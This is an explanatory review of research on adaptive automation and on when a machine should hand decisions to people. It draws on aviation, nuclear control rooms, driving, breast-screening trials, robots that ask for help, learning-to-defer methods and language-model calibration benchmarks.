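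None of this accounts for automation failures. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 studies and found that people and machines together perform better in normal conditions when the machine does more, especially when it decides and acts. But the more the machine does, the worse they perform when it fails. Having the machine carry out actions may therefore help in normal conditions but do harm when the automation fails, because the person has stopped following it.

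### Noticing failures and keeping skills

Adaptive systems can also give work back to people to keep them involved. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with non-pilots, who did tracking and fuel-management tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. Two groups sometimes had to monitor the engines themselves, one on a fixed schedule and the other depending partly on their performance. A third group left the monitoring to the machine throughout.

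After a period of manual monitoring, participants were about 66% better at detecting automation failures. O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptation helps people deal with failures, and they considered the support "quite limited". The study of 24 pilots described above adds to that support, because the pilots who monitored the engines for ten minutes in the easy phase caught more failures in the last 20 minutes, after the machine had taken the monitoring back.

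Doing a task by hand seems to help people supervise it afterwards. But periods of manual control on a fixed schedule also produced this benefit, so it did not depend on measuring the operator's state.

Adaptive automation also helps attention over a period of minutes, and its advocates make the larger claim that it preserves manual skill. Skill fades over months or years, so a direct test would follow operators for that long and then compare how well they work without the machine. An hour in a simulator gives only weak evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008), for example, had students look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with different amounts of automation. The researchers found some loss of manual skill when the system both diagnosed faults and carried out the repairs, and they recommended intermediate automation where people need to keep their skills.

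*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 empirical articles. It reports, based on work by Sauer and colleagues, that automation helps people retain manual skills if they decide when to use it. This is evidence for adaptable automation, but it does not show that a machine monitoring the operator's state would have the same effect.

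Such a machine could even worsen the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, because an operator who is relieved at every overload practises mostly in easy conditions. Regular manual practice, including difficult moments in a simulator, avoids this. O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale, an American designer of small nuclear reactors, in 2016 and learned that it planned to have its operators occasionally do automated tasks by hand.

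### What the government reviews concluded

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance. Its effects on workload and situation awareness were mixed, and depended partly on what it was compared with. Workload was likely to be lower than with manual work but higher than with constant automation. They also criticized many experiments for comparing adaptive automation only with no automation, which made it impossible to tell whether the adaptation itself had contributed anything.

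The results may not apply to nuclear plants. Most participants were students with little training, using simplified desktop simulations. A reactor has a crew of trained professionals, many more displays and controls, and emergencies that involve several systems at once. A student who struggles with a new task may need help that an experienced operator would find distracting. The reverse is also possible, since experts have more skill to lose.

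A review from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), found even fewer relevant studies. The team searched for research from 2014 to 2023, found 2,555 records and kept 133 articles for full review. Most of these were literature reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers. Only 13 used an adaptive system in aviation, and several of those did not move tasks according to the operator's state. For example, one tested a holographic checklist for a pilot flying alone, and another tested whether explanations made pilots trust a flight-planning program more.

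Vogl and colleagues found the systems too different to compare directly, so they used their own judgement to draw up ten recommendations. The first is to monitor the operator's workload, fatigue and situation awareness in real time and adjust the division of tasks accordingly. Others are to keep manual control available and to train people to detect failures. The most relevant of the 13 articles, by Aricò and colleagues (2016), supports the first recommendation. In simulated air traffic control, automation that came on when brain waves showed a high workload improved performance and reduced workload. But the review does not estimate how large a benefit designers should expect, and its recommendations are better treated as advice for designing further experiments.

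Saghafian and colleagues similarly concluded from their 14 articles, six about cars and five about aerospace, that adaptive automation could improve performance, depending on the situation and on whether events stayed within what the designers had planned for. People were better at handling unexpected events. The articles disagreed, however. One noted that a few studies had found no significant difference in performance between adaptive and other systems. Another did not find that either adaptive or adaptable automation could maximise performance while maintaining situation awareness.

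### Newer trials with air traffic controllers

Some newer systems try to act before the operator is overloaded. *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* (2017) describes one that judges the quality of a controller's decisions and offers support before workload rises. In an experiment, this support improved safety and efficiency compared with manual control. This comparison doesn't show whether adapting the support to the controller helped, because constant support might have done as well.

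A European project called CODA has tested a more ambitious system with professional controllers. The system predicts upcoming traffic and the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, then proposes flights for an AI assistant to handle. At a higher setting, it assigns the flights itself, and the controller can take them back. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a trial with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. The controllers were more vigilant and more aware of the situation, with less stress and fatigue, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic.

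The system did not significantly change the controllers' mental workload, which was one of the things it was meant to control. Bonelli attributes this partly to the effort of learning a new system and partly to the need to monitor the flights the AI was handling. That need is unlikely to disappear with practice as long as the controller remains responsible for those flights. CODA's own news page nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. Four people are too few to settle the question, and Bonelli reports no comparison with the same assistant working on a fixed schedule.

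The trial found no measurable increase in the number of flights the controllers could handle. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), who work on the same project, write in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* that it has not demonstrated a gain in capacity. They describe CODA as an early exploration and limit it to support tasks, leaving the controller to keep aircraft apart. According to the project's news page, CODA has reached level 2 on a technology-readiness scale, where level 9 is a system proven in normal use.

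Nuclear plants are also not close to using such systems. O'Hara and Higgins found adaptive features in several reactor designs, but operators decided when to change the level of automation in all of them. The researchers did not expect designers to use other triggers soon.

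## Who should decide when control changes hands?

Some researchers think that people should always decide when control changes hands, as the operators do in these reactor designs. Charles Billings and David Woods argued for what they called human-centred automation, in which people have final authority over a machine and only people may change who does what.

One reason to let the person decide is that whoever must answer for the result should have the power to determine it. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances (quoted in Inagaki, 2011, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*). The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett similarly argues in *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (Aerospace America) that people cannot delegate responsibility for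 a safe outcome.

Another reason is predictability. If a machine takes over when a workload score passes 70, a pilot who cannot tell 69 from 71 will not know when to expect it. The switching software can also fail, so the pilot has to monitor it, which adds to the workload the software was meant to reduce. Inagaki describes a 1994 crash at Nagoya in which the pilot and autopilot worked against each other. The pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to descend without properly cancelling the setting. The autopilot treated the pilot's force on the controls as a disturbance and climbed harder.

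William Rouse, whose work on adaptive aiding began in the 1970s, argued in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for arranging help when they most need help. Anyone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. The machine therefore has to start the handover in some cases.

Early experiments gave some support to both sides. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found in 1993 that tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. A year later, Harris and colleagues found that letting people decide when to switch might work less well than letting the computer decide if workload changed suddenly. But Hilburn and colleagues found in 1993 that letting the computer switch on its own had a slight disadvantage compared with requiring the person's approval.

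### How operators give up work

The simplest way to give up a task is to ask, by pressing a button or telling a colleague. The operator can also delegate a named task, as a supervisor would. For instance, a pilot might tell the machine to hold an altitude or give it the larger task of flying the whole approach. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes several studies in which delegation improved performance. People did better when they could delegate larger tasks, even when they had to go back to fully manual control. Le Blanc and Oxstrand call this promising but want to see it work in something as complex as a reactor.

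In *Designing by Degree*, naval experts also compared forms of delegation for an uncrewed vessel. One scheme delegated tasks, another delegated goals, and a third used different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. The experts thought the third scheme best reflected operations, regulations and the available technology, but they judged the designs without testing their performance.

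Standing instructions let people decide in advance, under less pressure, when control will change hands. The Aegis combat system on warships, for example, operates in battle under a small set of rules. In one mode the crew control everything, in another the system prepares a weapon but a person must press the fire button, and in a third the system defends the ship by itself because a person might be too slow. A crew that chooses the third mode in advance consents to actions it will not have time to approve. However, standing instructions cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

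All of these methods except standing instructions require someone to notice in time that they need help. People often ask late, and *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* (Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues, 2017) gives a partly social explanation. Company culture, rank or personality can make pilots reluctant to admit that they are overloaded, and many underestimate how much stress affects them. Keeping track of workload is itself a task, which a busy pilot may drop. The other pilot may not notice the overload either, because it is hard to see from outside.

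Dorneich and colleagues tested a display called the Crew Workload Manager, which shows both pilots' workload as low, medium or high, with a five-minute history. If one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low, a message points this out. The pilots then decide whether to move a task.

Six men, one of whom had a private pilot's licence, each worked in an airliner simulator beside a partner who was secretly part of the research team. The pair shared five simple tasks but could pass only the radio task between them. A script varied the pace so that one person periodically had too much to do and the other too little. With the display, the time their workloads were out of balance in a 15-minute trial fell from 190 to 125 seconds in one arrangement of tasks and from 212 to 161 in the other. Appropriate requests and offers to move the radio task rose from 2.2 to 3.7 per trial. Inappropriate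 ones rose from 0.9 to 1.3, which may be due to chance. Performance on the tasks did not change significantly.

The participants always did the trials without the display first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although they had trained for long enough that Dorneich and colleagues expected little further learning. A bigger limitation is that the display showed the workload the script was designed to produce instead of measuring it. Participants found the display almost always right, but a real one would depend on workload classifiers, which are much less accurate on new people. Still, a pilot can ignore a mistaken display, while the same mistake would cause an unwanted handover if the machine moved tasks by itself.

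### Consent and veto

Some schemes fall between full human authority and full machine authority, with the machine proposing a change of control. Under a consent scheme, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, nothing happens until the person agrees. Under a veto scheme, level 6, the machine goes ahead unless the person objects in time. The two differ most when the person does not answer. A pilot who has fainted would keep the task under a consent scheme but lose it under a veto scheme. The veto scheme would also remove the task from a pilot who is merely busy and may want to keep it.

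Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear plant, in which a tube in a steam generator breaks and the operators have to shut off a pipe. The veto scheme gave the shortest expected time to finish the job. Level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operators, gave them the least mental workload. The best level of authority therefore depended on whether time or workload mattered more.

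Considering a proposal takes effort, even when the proposal is helpful. In an experiment by Kaber and Riley that Le Blanc and Oxstrand review, a computer monitored people's performance on a secondary task to determine when the level of automation should change. The change was compulsory for some participants and only suggested to others. Participants performed better when it was compulsory, and Kaber and Riley put the difference down to the work of evaluating each suggestion.

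An experiment with 60 people on a simulated process-control task compared letting them change the automation freely, prompting them, and requiring them to choose. All three reduced the harmful effects of loud noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Requiring a choice had a marginal advantage. These results are more favourable than those from Harris's tired participants, and suggest that people under stress may accept help more readily than people who are tired.

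### Brain signals, buttons and noise

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) compared switching by the machine with switching by the user. They ran two experiments with 40 students each and analysed data from 36 in each. The students tracked a target, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automatic monitoring system. In the first experiment, the system used NASA's brain-wave engagement index to switch the tracking task between student and machine. In the second, students pressed the space bar when they wanted the machine to track for ten seconds. Half the students in each experiment were yoked to the other half and had no control over the switches.

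| Group | Average workload rating |
|---|---|
| Brain waves controlled the switches | 58.6 |
| Yoked to the brain-wave group | 63.3 |
| Students controlled the switches | 73.5 |
| Yoked to the students with the button | 60.5 |

The students with the button rated their workload significantly higher than both their yoked partners and the brain-wave group did. They also managed fuel worse than their yoked partners. Because those partners had received exactly the same help, the difference probably reflects the effort of deciding when to ask for it. The brain-wave group did not differ significantly from its own yoked group in workload or task performance. The brain-based system's advantage may therefore have come from sparing people that decision, with the brain signals contributing little.

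Performance did not differ significantly between the brain-wave and button groups, but the comparison drew on two separate experiments and did not equalise the amount of automation. The ten-second limit also forced anyone who wanted a longer rest to keep pressing the bar. Most students with the button left the tracking to the machine only about 7% of the time, though a few did so for up to 40%. A button that handed over the task until the student took it back would have required fewer decisions.

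Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) gave people much more practice. Their 36 participants trained for three hours on a highly automated process-control simulation, then worked for four hours in noisy and quiet conditions. Events in the simulation changed the automation for one group, participants' own performance changed it for another, and a third group changed it themselves. No method clearly led to better performance. The people who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose performance triggered the changes reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

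Sauer's workload results are the opposite of Bailey's. Sauer's participants had longer to learn when automation was useful. A change triggered by poor performance may also remind people that they are doing badly, whereas Bailey's brain-based system gave no such obvious signal of failure. Whether people find machine-initiated switching stressful may therefore depend on what triggers it.

Other comparisons are mixed. Kidwell and colleagues found that people detected more changes when they controlled the automation than when their performance triggered it, but their workload was also higher. In Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski's *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. Production was fastest when the robot adjusted its speed to how close the person was. People who set the speed with buttons felt more autonomy but found the task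 more demanding.

Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann ran online studies with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers, some of whom could switch between help with information and help with decisions. Those who could switch rarely did, but having the option increased their sense of autonomy without hurting performance or raising workload. In an earlier study by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell, however, people who could choose their level of automation tended to pick low levels and performed worse than people with a fixed level, except when the automation failed.

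None of these experiments gives a strong reason to take the decision away from people in ordinary work. The case for giving it to the machine is stronger when a person has no time to decide.

### Rejecting a takeoff

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1. Once it has reached V1, the pilots should take off and then make an emergency landing. They may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and begin to close the throttles. BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), an article for business pilots, gives an example in which starting to stop two seconds after V1 adds about 500 feet to the stopping distance, and the aircraft runs off the runway. Even trained pilots can hesitate. In Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot recalls losing time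 during a low-speed rejected takeoff by trying to diagnose the problem.

In 2000, Inagaki used a probability model to analyse who should decide whether to abort a takeoff after an engine failure alert. In the model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may be unable to tell whether it is right. The pilot may also misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. The consequences of a wrong or late decision depend on the circumstances. Inagaki proved that the decision should neither be fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, the takeoff decision speed. If the pilot might hesitate when the aircraft is almost at V1, the computer should decide. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

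A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs 1 unit and responding too late to a real failure costs 10. The machine stops the aircraft at every alarm, so its only mistakes are unnecessary stops. The pilot recognises every false alarm but sometimes responds too late to a real one. This happens once in 1,000 real failures far below V1, where there is plenty of time, and half the time when the aircraft is almost at V1. The average costs per alarm are:

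machine's cost = share of alarms that are false × 1

pilot's cost = share of alarms that are real × chance of responding too late × 10

| Share of alarms that are real | Machine decides | Pilot decides, far below V1 | Pilot decides, almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Far below V1, the pilot is the better choice in every row. Just below V1, the machine is better even if half its alarms are false, because waiting for the pilot often means stopping too late. But if fewer than one alarm in six is real, the pilot is the better choice there too, because the machine's unnecessary stops do more harm than the pilot's delays.

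An alarm can fall below that threshold even if it rarely goes off by mistake. If engines fail at this point in one takeoff in a million, and the alarm is false in ten in a million, only one alarm in 11 is real, so the pilot should decide.

The threshold also depends on how much harm a late response and an unnecessary stop would each cause. An unnecessary stop at high speed can be dangerous, and Inagaki notes that unnecessary rejected takeoffs lead to overrun accidents every year. If a late response were only twice as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the machine should decide only when more than half its alarms are real.

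Better displays might let the pilot keep the decision by reducing the delay. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in experiments that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between person and computer did.

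### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) similarly compare a warning with automatic braking when a driver has not reacted to sudden braking ahead. A warning prevents an accident only if the car detects the danger, the car detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds in time. The chance that a warning works is the product of these three probabilities, while automatic braking needs only the first two. If the probabilities are 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents 66% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. If the car detects only half of the dangers, automatic braking still prevents more accidents than a warning, but only 50% compared with 35%.

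False alarms are the main reason to warn the driver instead of braking automatically. In safe traffic, the car would brake by mistake as often as it would warn by mistake, but sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. The car could reduce these mistakes by waiting for more information, but waiting harms a warning more than automatic braking because the driver also needs time to respond.

Designers can limit the machine's authority by letting the driver overrule it. Inagaki calls this soft protection. For example, the steering wheel becomes stiffer when the driver is about to move into the path of another car, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's input for a while. Drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it may not stop every mistake. Being able to overrule the machine also helps little in an emergency that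 lasts two seconds.

### Responsibility

To keep drivers attentive, regulators have sometimes limited a machine's authority. Inagaki reported in 2011 that automatic braking in Japan was set up to reduce the damage from a collision, not to prevent one, because officials feared that drivers would rely on it and stop watching the road. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on a system that acts only in emergencies, since doing so in those few seconds would gain them nothing and could kill them.

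A rule that the person is always in charge can also lead to blaming someone who had no chance to act. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against holding operators responsible for an accident merely because they formally had full authority, if they had too little time to use it. The same applies to a veto. An operator who had a minute to reject a handover and understood what it would do can fairly be held responsible for allowing it. If the operator had only one second, responsibility should fall on the company that designed the trigger or the organisation that chose to use it.

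## How can a machine know that it is reaching its limits?

In Inagaki's analysis of rejected takeoffs, whether the pilot or the computer should decide depended partly on how often the engine alarm was right. Any machine that hands work to a person needs a similar estimate of its own reliability. The estimate may be low because part of the machine has failed, because conditions are outside its operational design domain, or because it cannot decide an ordinary case. Rain on a motorway can cause all three problems. Water can get into a camera and cause a fault, and a downpour may be heavier than the car was designed for. Even in light rain, a car with no faults may be unable to tell a puddle from a hole.

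A machine usually has to give up the whole task after a fault or when it leaves its domain. When it is uncertain about a case, it only needs to defer, which means passing that single decision to a person and carrying on with the rest.

### Faults and unfamiliar conditions

Machines find many faults by testing themselves. Software can check that a sensor's readings are physically possible, for example that a car's measured speed has not jumped from 50 to 90 km/h in a tenth of a second. A frozen computer cannot report its own failure, so designers add a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that raises an alarm if the computer stops sending it a regular signal.

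A sensor that drifts slowly can pass such tests because its readings remain plausible. Redundant sensors help because if two disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three the machine can use the majority reading. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance that at least two of the three fail is about 3 in a million. This assumes that they fail independently, but ice can block all of an aircraft's airspeed probes at once, and the majority may then be wrong.

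A fault is easiest to deal with when the old way of working is still available. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software failures prevented the AI from analysing 342 examinations in a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists read each of these examinations instead, following the standard process.

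A machine monitors the conditions around it to detect the edge of its operational design domain. A car can compare its position with a map of the roads it is designed for, measure rain and light, and check how far ahead its cameras can see the lane markings. The map may show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, but it will not show roadworks that began that morning.

This kind of monitoring covers only the conditions that designers thought to list. Software can also check whether a new input resembles anything the machine was built to handle. *DROM* (2026) describes a robot that compares each written request with a fixed set of skills and passes unclear requests to a language model. Requests that needed several skills in sequence should not have matched any single skill, but 20% matched exactly one, so the software wrongly treated them as simple requests it could handle.

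Detecting that something is wrong may also be easier than identifying what it is. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a failure detector for robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. On real robots, the detector correctly identified the type of failure 54–57% of the time for tasks it had seen in training and 16–22% of the time for new tasks. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

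### Confidence and calibration

In ordinary cases, the usual warning sign is a low confidence estimate. A program that classifies images, for example, gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score serves as its confidence. Like workload estimates, these scores need to be calibrated, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

A designer can check whether a program's confidence is accurate by grouping its past answers by confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. Suppose the program gave 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and only 800 were right. The program is overconfident, and the designer can treat its 95% as 80% in future.

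To be useful, a program's confidence scores need to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A program that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a person cannot use its scores to decide which answers to check.

### When to ask

Once a machine has a calibrated estimate, it can compare the expected cost of deciding by itself with the expected cost of asking. Let p be the machine's chance of being right and h the person's error rate. The machine should defer when:

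(1 − p) × cost of error > cost of asking + h × cost of error

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100, asking carries a loss of 5 and the person is wrong 3% of the time. The total expected loss from asking is then 5 + 3 = 8, so the machine should defer if its own chance of error is above 8%, that is, when p is below 92%. If fatigue raises the person's error rate to 10%, the total rises to 15 and the threshold falls to 85%, so the machine should ask a tired person less often. It should also ask less often if the person has to interrupt important work to answer. If the interruption raises the loss from asking alone to 20 and the person is rested, the threshold is 77%.

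The rule fails when the machine is overconfident. If its confidence is 95% but it is right only 80% of the time, it keeps a decision with an expected loss of 20, when handing it over would have meant a loss of 8.

The person's average error rate can also mislead, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If the machine has an 80% chance of being right on a case, the average error rate of 3% implies that it should ask the person. But if people are wrong 18% of the time on similar cases, the expected loss is 23 from asking and 20 from deciding alone, so the machine should decide alone. The rule works best if the machine can estimate h for each case.

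### Learning where people do better

Learning to defer trains a model to make this comparison. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the method to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition, in which a program could decline to classify a character. Later researchers also modelled what happens after the program declines. In a common version, the training data include the correct answer to each case and the answer a person gave. The model has one output for each possible answer and another for "defer", which training strengthens on cases the person got right. In use, the model defers if the "defer" output is the highest. In effect, it defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right, without accounting for any drawbacks of asking the person.

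Most such systems assume that the person's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of mammograms without cancer early in the morning, but 71.7% late in the morning. They therefore let the deferral decision depend on the time and on whether the person's recent answers were right. In a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the day, this raised a standard accuracy score from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

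They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday pictures. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, although the smallest gain may be due to chance. In simulations based on the same people, most of the gain came from learning when each person usually tired. Feedback on recent answers added little, though it helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern. But the system can measure the person's accuracy only on cases it defers to them, so if it rarely defers, it may not detect that the person has recovered.

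Asking a person for help can make them more tired. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system that counts the cases it has already passed to a person and uses that count to decide whether to pass on another. It was more accurate than earlier methods when both sent people the same share of cases. The study simulated people whose performance improves as they warm up, then declines, and does not recover until the next session. Real people recover during breaks and also get tired from work that the system cannot count.

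Sometimes passing the whole decision to the person wastes the machine's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an artificial task in which the machine and the person each have different information. For example, suppose there are four equally likely diagnoses and each party's information can rule out two of them. Either party alone would be right half the time, but together they could always identify the correct diagnosis. The machine should therefore pass on its information when it defers to the person.

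### Mammography

Breast screening is one of the best-tested uses of these ideas. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind that learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic AI without retraining it. CoDoC needs past cases, each with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. From these, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. It then defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. In cancer screening, few women have the disease, so the raw figures are erratic, and CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores.

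On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than the normal reading by two people, found as many cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms with only three of five commercial AI systems for chest X-rays, but Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral strategy could have significantly improved the other two. All these results came from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings "hypothetical".

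The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a simpler system. It randomly assigned 105,934 women attending screening to normal reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in images with higher scores.

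| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial's final results after a two-year follow-up. Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they include those the radiologists missed. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but did not show that AI reduced these cancers. Lund University's *AI support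 in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in this way.

MASAI provides good evidence that a machine can help decide how much human attention a case receives. However, the AI's score estimated the risk of cancer, not the AI's own uncertainty. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of assigning readers from that of marking suspicious areas.

A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk examinations without a human reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed both in this way and by two radiologists. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also called back 14.8% more women for further tests. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening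 trial* (2026) reports that England launched a trial in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women.

### Robots that ask when several actions are plausible

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions often has more than two options, and people may give it ambiguous orders. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a person telling a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide whether to ask which bowl the person means.

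In KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five a confidence score. These scores do not have to be calibrated, because KnowNo sets its threshold using examples for which the researchers know the right action.

Suppose there are 99 examples and the robot should succeed at least 90% of the time. The software looks up the score that the language model gave to the right action in each example, ranks these scores from highest to lowest, and takes the 90th as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.25. If the plastic bowl scores 0.50 and the metal one 0.40, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.80 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

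If new situations resemble the examples, the actions the robot keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average. The robot then achieves the promised success rate, provided the person always answers correctly. The guarantee would not hold if a tired person chose the metal bowl, or if the robot moved from a kitchen to a workshop. In tests, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives.

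The guarantee holds even when confidence scores are poor, but the set then contains too many actions, so the robot asks too often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces this problem by training the language model to produce smaller sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates doubt about what the person wants from doubt about whether the robot's planned movements would achieve it. This reduced overconfidence when the robot could not do what the person wanted.

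Long tasks are harder because one mistake changes everything that follows. KnowNo handles a series of steps by using the lowest score that a right action received at any step. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead runs complete tasks with different thresholds for asking for help and checks how often the robot succeeds. *INSIGHT* (2025) found that conformal prediction had shortcomings for long sequences of movements and trained a separate program to recognise patterns of uncertainty over time. The program was most reliable when people had labelled its training data in detail, which takes a lot of work.

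### What language models know about their own knowledge

Language models can answer questions on almost any subject, even when they do not know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often they guess in such cases. Its factual questions cover subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals.

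By December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

A model's breadth of knowledge is separate from its ability to detect gaps in that knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A low rate alone does not make a model useful, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

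Models have improved quickly on both hallucination rate and accuracy. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 17%, and the highest accuracy was 57%. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

One reason models guess is that most tests reward it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, argues that this reinforces overconfidence during training. If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so an answer with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only if p is above 50%.

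Even a threshold of 50% is far below the 92% in the deferral example above. A model could do very well on this test and still guess too often to be used in a hospital, so developers have to set the threshold for each use according to how much harm an error would do.

An AI agent that carries out long tasks with software tools also needs more than factual knowledge. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that different decisions need different estimates of uncertainty. When planning, for instance, an agent has to estimate whether its plan is feasible and whether it needs help. It might know every relevant fact and still misjudge whether it has permission to delete a file.

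### Wrong and confident

The hardest case is a machine that is confident but wrong, because it doesn't ask for help and so nobody can catch the error. In KnowNo's single-step tasks, the robot narrows its options and asks a person to choose if several actions remain. The person can then notice if none is right and stop the robot. But if only one action remains, the robot carries it out without asking, even if it is wrong.

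Calibration can hide these errors because it is an average over all cases. Suppose a program gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence. It is right on 891 of 900 familiar cases but only 59 of 100 cases of an unfamiliar kind. That makes 950 right answers, so the program looks perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong on 41% of the unfamiliar cases, and the deferral rule, with its threshold of 92%, would not hand any of them to a person.

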